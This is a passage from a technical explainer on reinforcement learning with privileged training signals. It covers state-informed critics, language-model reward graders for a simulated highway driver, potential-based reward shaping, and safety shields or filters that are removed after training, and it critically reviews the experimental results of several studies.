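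The argument fails for a critic that receives only the state. Two histories can imply the same probabilities for the hidden state but lead the policy to act differently. Their true values then differ, but a state-only critic gives both the same average value, so at least one of its estimates is wrong. Baisero and Amato also show that a state often has no single correct value, because the policy's next action depends on the history, which the state does not determine.

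In the tiger puzzle, this error can discourage listening. Suppose the player listens in one round in ten, then opens the correct door, and guesses in the other nine. Listening carries a penalty of 0.1, so its true value is 0.9, while guessing is worth 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so a critic that receives only the tiger's location must give the same score before and after the player listens. With the update above and no discounting, that score settles at 0.54. After the penalty, listening appears to be worth 0.44, less than guessing, so training makes the player listen even less often. If the critic also receives the history, it can score the position after listening at 1, which gives listening its true value.

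Baisero and Amato tested this kind of problem in a game where one path leads to heaven and the other to hell. The player can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. Policies learned the game only when they were trained with a critic that saw both the history and the state. The state-only critic was competitive in one of eight tasks that required gathering or remembering information.

A state-only critic can still work well when the observation reveals nearly everything, as it did for Pinto and colleagues. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for a simulated drone trained to use its camera to chase another drone. In an open arena, the state-only critic did as well as an unbiased one. When a wall could hide the target, the unbiased critic did slightly better.

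The unbiased critic received the state and the policy's memory, which together are provably enough. The memory contains everything from the past that can affect the policy's next action, and the state contains everything that can affect how the world responds. The critic therefore does not need to process the whole history separately.

Removing the bias did not solve the task. When the wall was present, the drone hit it in roughly 35% to 40% of episodes with every critic whose policy learned to catch the target. A critic that received the state, the current image and the previous action did not produce a useful policy in either arena. Louette and colleagues attribute this to its lack of history, but the state-only critic had no history either and did much better, so something else must have contributed.

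### Why the extra information helps

The unbiasedness result shows that privileged information need not do harm on average, but it does not explain why it would help, since an ideal critic with only the history would already give the right scores. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps because learning to summarise a long history is difficult, and seeing the state makes this easier for the critic. In their view, a different state drawn at random from those consistent with the history would work as well in theory, and the true state is used because a simulator makes it available.

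Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identified a more specific benefit. In practice, a policy has a limited memory, and different histories can leave that memory the same. A driver that remembers only the latest image cannot distinguish a van that a child has just run behind from one that nobody has approached. This is *aliasing*. For a critic that receives only the policy's memory, they give an upper limit on the average error:

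$$\text{critic error} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The first three terms come from limited training, the limited range of functions the critic can represent, and a mismatch between the situations it trains on and the later ones it uses to make predictions. The last term comes from aliasing and disappears when the critic also receives the state, because the critic can then distinguish the two vans even though the policy still cannot.

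Lambrechts and colleagues show that the critic's error raises the upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best policy with the same memory. Removing the aliasing term therefore lowers this limit, but another term in it may grow because the policy's update now has to fit scores that vary with facts outside the policy's memory. The results assume a fixed rule for updating the memory and a critic that is a weighted sum of preset features, whereas most current systems learn both with neural networks.

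The critic does not need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that any extra signal that depends on the state leaves the expected update unbiased if the critic also receives the history. The proof again averages the scores over whatever the history leaves uncertain. The signal could even be the action an informed expert would take, in which case the critic would use the expert's advice to judge the situation without the policy having to copy it.

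Extra signals can also come from outside a simulator. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes training real robots with critics that use sensors the finished policy lacks. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) considered policies whose observations arrive late. After an attempt ends, the critic can train on the state at the time the policy acted, because a later observation in the recording shows it.

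Giving the critic more information does not always help. Ebi and colleagues built an artificial task in which the reward depended almost entirely on two of five hidden features. Total reward over training averaged about 106,000 without privileged information, 123,000 when the critic received those two features with the policy's own observations, and 119,000 when it received the full state. Results varied by about 18,000 between runs, so this does not establish that the two features were better than the full state. On a card-matching task, however, the critic with the full state had trouble learning, which the researchers attribute to the many irrelevant details in it. They propose testing in advance whether a signal improves predictions of future reward based on the history alone.

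### Averaging scores instead of actions

A critic that receives the pedestrian's position can train the driver at the parked van without passing that position on. With a pedestrian behind the van on 1 pass in 10, the correct scores are:

| | Pedestrian present (10%) | Nobody there (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for stopping | 0 | -1 | -0.9 |
| Score for driving on | -100 | 0 | -10 |
| Informed teacher's action | Stop | Drive on | Stop on 10% of passes |

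The student observes the same thing in both cases, so training combines the scores in each row, and the student learns to stop every time.

Imitation and a critic apply the same two operations in a different order. The teacher chooses the best action in each state, and imitation then averages those choices. With a critic, training averages the scores first and then favours the action with the best average:

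$$\text{imitation: } \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\text{best action in } s\big], \qquad \text{critic: } \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[Q(h,s,a)\big].$$

The teacher's labels omit the hundredfold difference in penalty, but the critic's scores include it. Averaging those scores over the possible states also gives the student's expected reward, which is what it needs to maximise.

The student can also learn to slow down and look, which the informed teacher never demonstrates. With the same penalty of 0.2 as before, its average score can reach -0.2, which is better than stopping. But the critic scores the student's own driving, so slowing down earns this score only once the student also brakes for the pedestrians it then sees. Early in training, the student may slow down and still hit the pedestrian, so it has to try slowing and braking together often enough to learn that the combination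 raises its score.

*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) reports a similar compromise in a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. The critic received the exact condition of each thruster, while the policy received only the robot's motion and its position relative to the goal. With four faulty thrusters, the policy reached the goal and held its position in 70.2% of attempts. A version without memory succeeded in 66.4%, so most of the policy's success did not depend on inferring the faults over time.

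A policy that also received the thrusters' condition during use succeeded in 82.4% of attempts. The gap was widest when all four faulty thrusters had failed completely, at 80.1% against 52.2%. A policy trained with neither faults nor a privileged critic succeeded in only 4.8% of attempts, but that comparison does not separate the benefit of the critic from that of practising with faults.

### Limits of the guarantee

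The unbiasedness results describe an average over unlimited experience with a perfect critic, but actual training uses finite batches. In a batch of 20 passes of the van, there is about a 12% chance that none has a pedestrian, and every score in that batch then favours driving on. These errors cancel out over many batches, but it takes more batches when the danger is rarer.

Errors in the critic do not cancel out in the same way. If it scores a collision at -5 instead of -100, driving on averages -0.5, which looks better than stopping, so a policy that follows these scores learns to drive on. In this example, any collision score above -9 reverses the decision. The recorded penalties should correct the critic, but only while the simulated car still collides often enough for the critic to learn from them. Ebi and colleagues note that even with the correct inputs, the usual estimate of an action's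 advantage is unbiased only if the critic's predictions are exact.

Even a perfect critic would not give the policy the information hidden from it. López and Cruz tested delays of up to 16 steps in eight simulated control tasks. Using their critic improved results in six of the tasks compared with an otherwise identical method, though some gains were very small, and the policies still performed poorly at the longest delay. Also giving the policy its own recent actions generally helped further, because it could use them to estimate what had changed since its last observation.

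Once developers remove the critic, its estimates of what is likely to go wrong are gone too. The policy stops at the van, but its output doesn't include the probability of a pedestrian or the penalty for hitting one. The policy also keeps the trade-off it learned in training. If pedestrians had appeared on only 1 pass in 1,000 in the simulator, driving on would have averaged -0.1 and stopping about -1, so the policy would have learned to drive on. It would keep doing so on a street where pedestrians were far more common, unless it could observe some difference between that street and the simulator.

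Developers can train a separate estimator to use after the critic is removed. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez added a network that estimates each thruster's condition from the robot's last 32 observations and passes the estimate to the policy. An operator can read the estimate for an indication of which thrusters have failed, but success was 11 percentage points lower than with their best policy. Making the estimate readable explains at most part of that loss, because with four faults the same design with an untrained estimator scored 64.4%, about six points below the best policy.

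## A highway driver scored by a language model

A grader supplies part of the reward, unlike the critics in the previous section. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one on simulated highways. A language model scored every move a small driving policy made in training, and the policy then drove without it.

The language model was far larger than the policy but received only part of what the policy observed. Whatever the policy learned from it therefore came from the language model's judgement, not from extra information.

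### Training and scoring the policy

The policy observes the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their present speeds. At each step the policy moves left, moves right, speeds up, slows down or makes no change. It is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and it learns by estimating the future reward of each action. The simulator's own reward rises with speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, falls when the car crashes, and lies between 0 and 1.

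The researchers scored the driving with Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, two language models small enough to run on a single graphics card. After each move, the model received a short text describing the action and the car's speed and time to collision in its current lane before and after the move, and returned a score from 0 to 10. The researchers prompted it to prioritise avoiding collisions, keep to about 30 metres per second when safe, and favour smooth driving. The prompt left out the neighbouring lanes, so the score could not account for whether another lane would have been safer.

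Let $R$ be the simulator's reward and $s$ the model's score divided by 10. Anvar and colleagues combined them in three ways:

$$\text{dense: } R + s, \qquad \text{averaged: } \tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad \text{centred: } R + \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \text{ rescaled to } [0,1].$$

The centred version was meant to let a poor score count against an action. Before rescaling, its total ranges from -0.5 to 1.5. Rescaling to 0–1 adds 0.5 and halves the result, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}s$, the same as the averaged version. The dense reward is twice as large. Doubling every reward does not change which policy earns the most, so all three formulas have the same best policy. The larger dense rewards could still affect training, but any difference between the averaged and centred results must come from chance or an implementation detail that the formulas omit.

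### How the policies drove without the model

The researchers trained every policy on one simulated highway, for either 20,000 or 50,000 steps. They ran 100 test episodes on each of three roads: that highway, a more computationally demanding version of it, and a road with merging traffic. They also had each language model drive by itself, choosing actions from all four numbers. The results below are for the more demanding highway, with the policies trained for 50,000 steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

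| Driver | Episodes without a collision | Lane changes per episode | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained without a language model | 89% | 4.47 | 0.68 |
| Qwen driving | 87% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Gemma driving | 91% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Policy scored by Qwen, dense | 91% | 2.07 | 0.32 |
| Policy scored by Qwen, averaged | 57% | 7.83 | 0.78 |
| Policy scored by Qwen, centred | 80% | 8.22 | 0.70 |
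| Policy scored by Gemma, dense | 95% | 2.45 | 0.23 |
| Policy scored by Gemma, averaged | 99% | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| Policy scored by Gemma, centred | 97% | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The main finding of Anvar and colleagues is that the policies took on the language models' excessive caution. The Gemma results support this well. Six policies trained with Gemma's scores were each tested on three roads, and in all 18 results the policy was slower and crashed less often than the one trained for the same time without a language model. Their speed scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for the policies trained without one. Gemma was not running in any of these tests, so the caution had become part of the policy. The policies were still faster than Gemma itself, which never changed lanes and drove at close to the minimum speed.

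Qwen's dense policies were slower than the unscored ones on every road, but the averaged policy in the table was faster than both Qwen and the unscored policy, and crashed far more often than either. The averaged result also contradicts the paper's summary that the scored policies consistently fell between Qwen and the unscored policy.

Results can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the reward formula. With Qwen as the grader, the averaged policy's success rate was 20 to 27 percentage points below the centred policy's in all six comparisons, although the two rewards are mathematically identical. The six comparisons come from only two pairs of policies, each tested on three roads.

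The unscored policies came from a single random seed (42), and the study gives one result for each combination of model, formula and training time. It therefore cannot show how much of Gemma's 6-to-10-point highway advantage in the table would remain if the training were repeated. Smaller differences are even less reliable, since with 100 test episodes the gap between 89% and 91% is two crashes. The drop in speed is much larger and more consistent, though longer training alone also slowed the unscored policy, from 0.83 to 0.68.

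### Why a slow car can score as a safe one

In this simulator, the other vehicles start ahead of the car and pull away if it drives slowly, leaving it on an emptier road. Gemma avoided a collision in 94% of episodes on the training highway, at an average of about 20.5 metres per second. Anvar and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator probably makes slow driving look safer than it is. On a real highway, faster traffic would have to brake for the car or overtake it, and the success rate would not include a crash between two other drivers because it counts only the car's own collisions.

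The prompt may also have favoured slowing down. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind another doing 25, the time to collision is 8 seconds. Slowing to 27 raises it to about 20 seconds. According to the prompt, a higher time to collision is safer, so braking usually improved one of the two measurements the model received. The benefit of speed appeared only as an instruction. When the models drove by themselves, they often neglected a similar instruction. At 25 metres per second with a time to collision of 6 seconds, both models held their speed where the researchers thought a person would accelerate. When the time to collision was 1 second in the current lane and 4 seconds in the right lane, both braked instead of moving over.

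A score can encourage caution even if it does not favour slow driving. In this simulator a collision ends the episode and scores are never negative, so driving longer without a crash can only add to a car's total. Suppose a fast driver earns 1 point a second and crashes after 20 seconds, for a total of 20, while a slower driver earns 0.45 a second for the full 40 seconds, for a total of 18. If a grader gives both drivers an extra 0.5 a second, the totals become 30 and 38, and the slower driver now scores higher. Subtracting 0.5 from the scores, as the centred formula does, would have reduced this effect, but the rescaling restored it.

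*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in rewards written by language models, where a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to prolong the task.

### Added rewards that preserve the best policy

Researchers met this problem long before they used language models as graders. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. Klassen (2016) gives a simple version in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move gains 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and a cyclist that repeats this long enough earns more than it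 would by reaching the goal.

The slides explain a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the situation is. When the student moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is again the number that makes later rewards count for less. A move towards the goal still earns 3 extra points, but a move away now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points overall, the cost of the two moves.

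Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the student started and not on what it did. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, even when the student observes only part of the situation. Ng and colleagues showed that an added reward without this structure may change the best policy.

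The highway scores lack this structure. Suppose the car starts out slow on an empty road and the episode lasts 10 seconds, with no discounting. The simulator gives a reward of 0.9 per second for driving fast and 0.5 for driving slowly. An overcautious model scores fast driving at 0.4 and slow driving at 0.9.

| Reward used in training | Drives fast | Stays slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward | 9.0 | 5.0 | Fast |
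| Simulator's reward plus the score every second | 13.0 | 14.0 | Slow |
| Simulator's reward plus potential-based reward | 8.1 | 4.1 | Fast |

In the last row, the model's scores are used as potentials. A car that speeds up loses 0.5 immediately and the remaining 0.4 at the end of the episode. A car that stays slow loses all 0.9 at the end. Both totals fall by 0.9, so the model's lower score for speed no longer affects the choice between speeding up and staying slow. It might still slow learning, because the first attempt to speed up brings an immediate loss.

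Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply this idea to simulated robot tasks. They ask a small vision language model which of two images is closer to the goal. A second network learns a potential from the answers, and they set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Wrong answers can make the potential less useful, but they don't change which policy is best, so the researchers can use a small model even if it makes more mistakes. This guarantee covers only the best policy, and training may produce a worse one.

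Klassen notes that the best potential would be the highest future reward obtainable from each situation. With this potential, the added reward works much like the critic in the previous section, which also compares how promising the situation is before and after each move.

A potential-based reward can speed up learning, but it cannot add a goal that the original reward lacks. Anvar and colleagues turned to language models partly because hand-written rewards often miss the social side of driving. If the simulator gives no reward for letting another car merge, adding a potential-based reward will not make doing so worthwhile. The grader can have a lasting influence on what counts as good driving only if its scores can change the best policy, and in that case its errors can change it too.

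### Language models that write the reward

A language model can write the reward as code instead of scoring each move. Developers can then read the formula before training, which is far easier than checking 50,000 scores. In *LearningFlow* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote reward code for a policy in the CARLA driving simulator, set the amount of traffic the policy practised in, and revised both during training. In 100 tests in dense traffic, the policy succeeded 85% of the time at overtaking and 87% at merging, compared with 62% and 68% for standard reinforcement learning.

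This comparison does not separate the benefit of the reward from that of the practice schedule. An earlier method, AutoReward, changed only the reward, and after five revisions it reached 70% and 71%. Its first reward produced a policy that crashed in every merging test on an empty road.

Mistakes in reward code can encourage reckless driving rather than caution. This happened when Peng and colleagues removed the step in which the model analyses the task before writing code. The model then wrote a reward in which bonuses for speed could add up to more than the reward for finishing. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in grid puzzles, where the policy sometimes accumulated bonuses for intermediate steps without solving the puzzle. Their check flags a policy that earns a high reward but rarely succeeds, so it needs a measure of success separate from the reward.

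With this check and a list of common errors, a language model revised its own reward code. On a key-and-door puzzle, the policy succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward and 97.6% with the revised code. But on a lava-crossing puzzle, the policy succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward, 38% with the model's first version of the code and 54% after revisions. Much of the improvement on the key puzzle came from giving the model the list of errors, and in later comparisons where every version had the list, further revision gave no statistically reliable gain.

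In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 read summaries of a simulated car's attempts to steer round bends and recommended changes to the reward, which a person checked before each retraining. After the first revision, no run succeeded, because the new penalties outweighed the rewards for progress. After two more revisions, the typical distance from the lane centre over the last 200 training episodes was about 20% smaller than with the original reward, and the car spent longer in bends before an episode ended.

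Azarafza and colleagues' system also keeps a runtime guard in the car. A safety program decides when to override the policy with the help of about 100 driving rules that Claude wrote in advance, and a time to collision below 1.5 seconds counts as an emergency. Unlike the highway policy, this policy therefore does not have to be safe by itself. But they measured steering quality rather than collision rates, so their results do not show how much safety the guard adds.

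### Hints that remain in use

*HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a driving policy should depend less on the language model, because the model makes too many mistakes. The paper cites a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sound answers to only about 58% of driving questions. In the HCRMP method, the language model describes the traffic in 13 numbers, which the policy receives with its other observations. The language model also weights several critics, which judge qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency.

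The policy can learn to ignore a poor description that does not help predict the reward. It is less protected from poor weights, because they determine which qualities training favours. Giving more weight to comfort can change which policy is best, just as an added score can.

In dense traffic, the policy succeeded 87% of the time at overtaking and 86% at merging, close to the results of Peng and colleagues. The study's figures for standard reinforcement learning and AutoReward are identical to those of Peng and colleagues, but the two studies used different simulated towns, so its comparison with those methods may not be like for like. In a harder test with a hidden pedestrian, the car crashed in 27% of runs in light traffic and 39% in dense traffic, compared with 30% and 76% for AutoReward.

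The policy relied on the language model for these results, because it takes the model's descriptions as input. In another difficult scenario, the collision rate was 31% for the full system and 60% for a version built without the descriptions. If developers removed the language model after training, they would have to supply the 13 numbers another way or retrain the policy.

### Guidance withdrawn during training

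In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) removed the large model before training had finished. Their method, VLAJS, trains a robot arm with occasional suggestions from OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. OpenVLA is slow and succeeded at only about 40% of the tasks. The student works faster than OpenVLA. It also has better information, because it receives the exact positions of objects.

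The student learns from the task's reward plus a penalty for moving in a different direction from the teacher's suggestion:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reinforcement learning loss} + \lambda_t\,\big(1 - \cos\theta_t\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two movements. The penalty ignores how far the arm moves, so the student can make finer adjustments than the teacher. The program asks for suggestions at no more than a fifth of the steps. As the student's reward improves, the program asks less often and lowers $\lambda_t$. Once the improvement passes a set threshold, it switches the teacher off for good, and the student goes on learning from the task's reward alone.

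In the highway study, the grader's preferences were part of the reward until the last training step, so the policy had no chance to unlearn them. A VLAJS student keeps training after its teacher is removed, so it can unlearn a bad habit that lowers its reward, though early guidance may still have steered it towards one solution rather than another. Developers can also see how removing the teacher affects performance while they can still continue training. In the VLAJS experiments, the success rate generally held steady or kept rising after the removal.

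Moroncelli and colleagues compared methods after a fixed amount of practice on nine versions of their simulated tasks, with six training runs for each. Average success was 78% with VLAJS and 34% with reinforcement learning alone. A version that also switched the teacher off, but trained the student to copy the size as well as the direction of the teacher's movements, reached 35%. VLAJS did slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone on two of the nine versions, and on some tasks its success ranged from near zero to near 100% between runs.

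The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, using a separate vision system to estimate where the objects were. In 20 trials per task, the student succeeded 70% of the time at lifting a cube, 80% at picking one up and placing it, and 20% at turning a peg upright. OpenVLA scored 47% and 40% on the first two tasks, and the study gives no figure for it on the third. Twenty trials can't produce a score of 47%, so at least that figure must come from a different number of trials. The student's lead at placing the cube is large enough to be convincing, but its lead at lifting is less certain.

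## An agent whose safety shield is switched off after training

Unlike the highway grader, a shield stops some actions before they take effect. This can make training much safer and often faster, but the policy then practises in safer conditions than it will meet alone. In 2022, researchers at Graz University of Technology measured the effect by using a shield while training agents (programs that act by following a policy) to play a computer game, then switching the shield off.

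### How a shield chooses what to block

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defined two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield removes unsafe actions from the list of options before the agent chooses. A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

Both kinds of shield need a definition of safety and a simplified model of how the world can respond. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since another 6 litres could flow in before it can close.

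This shield assumes the worst. It blocks an action if any sequence of events that the model allows could then make a violation unavoidable. Other shields use probabilities. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the risk of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1).$$

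Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from there over the remaining $h-1$ steps. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky action.

Suppose a move leads to a safe corridor with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a trap, where even perfect play ends in a collision half the time. The move's risk is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the move, and one with a threshold of 0.5 allows it. The formula assumes the best possible play after the move, so a low risk means an accident is avoidable, but this particular agent may still fail to avoid it.

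### The snake experiment

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each exit from the next crossing, looking 15 steps ahead.

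In a first test, a simple agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it. The shield was running throughout the 96 wins, so they do not show what the agent had learned. The researchers then trained neural networks for 270,000 steps and tested them with the shield on and with it off.

One network trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that blocked any move with a risk above 0.01. Two more trained with *informed* shields, which also gave the agent a reward of -100 for each blocked move. Their risk thresholds were 0.01 and 0.5. The results below are for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the opponent. Each figure is the number of wins in 1,000 games.

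| Training | Shield off | Shield on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well, and the spread of 19 wins could be due to chance. With it off, the agent that had trained without a shield won 172 more games than the shielded one. All three shielded agents had earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, which made them look better.

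Wins are an imperfect measure of safety because an agent can avoid every collision and still lose if the other snake finishes its apples first. With the shield on, the agents lost only in this way. With it off, they could also lose by colliding, and the win counts do not separate the two kinds of loss.

Könighofer and colleagues therefore counted collisions separately. Every 10,000 training steps, they ran the current policies for 1,000 games without a shield and plotted the number lost to a collision. The agents trained without a shield collided less often than those trained with one. The difference was larger for the agents in the table than for a more cautious set, which received no reward for cutting off the opponent. Among the cautious agents, only penalties from the stricter of the two shields reduced collisions considerably.

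The table gives one result for each kind of training, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The agent trained without a shield was not safe either, since it collided in some of the 130 games it failed to win. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on when the agent is in use, however it was trained.

### Why the shielded agent did worse alone

An unshielded agent that steers into the other snake loses 100 points, and training lowers its estimate of that move's value. With an ordinary shield, the agent never makes the move, so training never corrects the estimate. The network still produces some value for the move, based on what it has learned about other moves. If that value is high, the agent will choose the move as soon as the shield is gone.

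The shield also changed which style of play worked well. All three shielded agents learned to hunt the other snake rather than collect apples at a safe distance. Hunting means getting close to the opponent, which is much less dangerous when a shield blocks the worst moves.

The parked van from the driving example shows that this can happen even if training works perfectly. Suppose a shield receives the pedestrian's position and stops the car whenever someone is about to step out. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a collision and 1 for a needless stop, the average costs per pass are:

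| Policy | Cost with the shield | Cost without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries to drive on | 0 | 10 |
| Always stops | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the car has a shield, the best policy is to try to drive on every time, but that same policy hits every pedestrian once the shield is removed. More training with the shield would not help, because the policy is already the best one for a car that has it.

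A penalty for each blocked action can change this. If the penalty is $k$, trying to drive on lowers the car's score by an average of $0.1k$ per pass, because the shield intervenes on 1 pass in 10. Slowing down to look lowers it by 0.2, so slowing down is better when $k$ is above 2. If the car could only stop or drive on, $k$ would have to be above 9 for stopping to be better. A penalty below the relevant threshold would lower the car's score without making it any safer once the shield is off.

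### Penalties for blocked actions

Alshiekh and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent punished for unsafe choices might still make them, and that the shield should therefore stay on after training. In the snake games, penalties recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins with the stricter shield and 43 with the more permissive one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the move that caused it. The agents also had little practice escaping the positions that follow a risky move, which probably made matters worse.

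Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the effect of the penalty's size. They used a *safety filter*, the usual name in robotics for a post-posed shield that changes an unsafe action as little as possible. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight while staying inside an area 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would break the safety limits. The penalty was a weight times the squared size of the filter's correction. The scores below measure how closely the drone followed the path, out of a maximum of 250.

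| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of 1 gave the best score with the filter on, but without the filter the drone could barely follow the path. A developer who chose the weight with the filter on would not have seen this problem. Without the filter, a weight of 10 worked much better on average, though its scores varied widely.

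With the filter off, every version of the drone broke the safety limits, even those that still flew well. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter.

### Which action to record

When a filter replaces an action, the training program can store the result with either the action the policy proposed or the filter's replacement.

If the program stores the policy's proposed action, the policy learns what happens when it proposes that action with the filter present. At the van, the record would contain "drive on" followed by a safe stop. If the program stores the filter's replacement instead, the filter acts more like a teacher, because the record contains a safe action and its result. But the policy still gets no evidence of how bad its own proposal was.

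Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that the training algorithm limits which action can be stored. An on-policy algorithm has to store the action the policy proposed, because the policy did not choose the filter's replacement, while an off-policy algorithm can store either. Their drone experiments used an on-policy algorithm, so they do not show whether storing the replacement would have made the drone less dependent on its filter.

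### A case where the policy was safer alone

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a filter with a more detailed penalty and obtained policies that were much safer without the filter. Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, $h(q)$, which measures how far position $q$ is from danger. In their navigation task it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter allows a velocity $v$ only if

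$$\nabla h(q)\cdot v \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(q),$$

which means that the agent can approach an obstacle no faster than $\alpha$ times its distance from it. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, an agent 2 metres away can approach at up to 2 metres per second, and an agent 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. If the policy proposes something faster, the filter substitutes the closest velocity that satisfies the rule.

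The penalty has two parts. One grows with how far the proposal breaks the rule, and the other with how far the proposal is from the filter's correction. The researchers tested every combination of filter and penalty in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Reached the goal, filter off | Reached the goal, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.4% | not reported |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | not reported |
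| Filter and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% |

Training with the filter alone gave the same result as in the snake games. The policy did almost perfectly with the filter, but when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy with no safety training.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 layouts. In the penalty-only version, the program calculates what the filter would have done but lets the policy's own action go ahead. The barrier function therefore grades actions without blocking them, and the policy learns from both the penalty and any collision that follows.

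The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster. When the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's movement, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty scored 91.7% after the filter was removed, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

The snake penalty was -100 for every blocked move, however dangerous. The barrier penalty shrank as the proposed action got closer to safe, so the policy could improve in small steps. This may be why the barrier penalty worked better, though the navigation task was also much simpler.

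Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with the filter and penalty, then ran it without the filter. It walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a robot without the safety training stumbled. For the stairs, the critic used in training had also received a scan of the ground, which the robot itself lacked. These demonstrations were reported without success rates and do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty.

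### Fading the shield out

Another approach is to remove the shield gradually while the agent is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, it must reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot.

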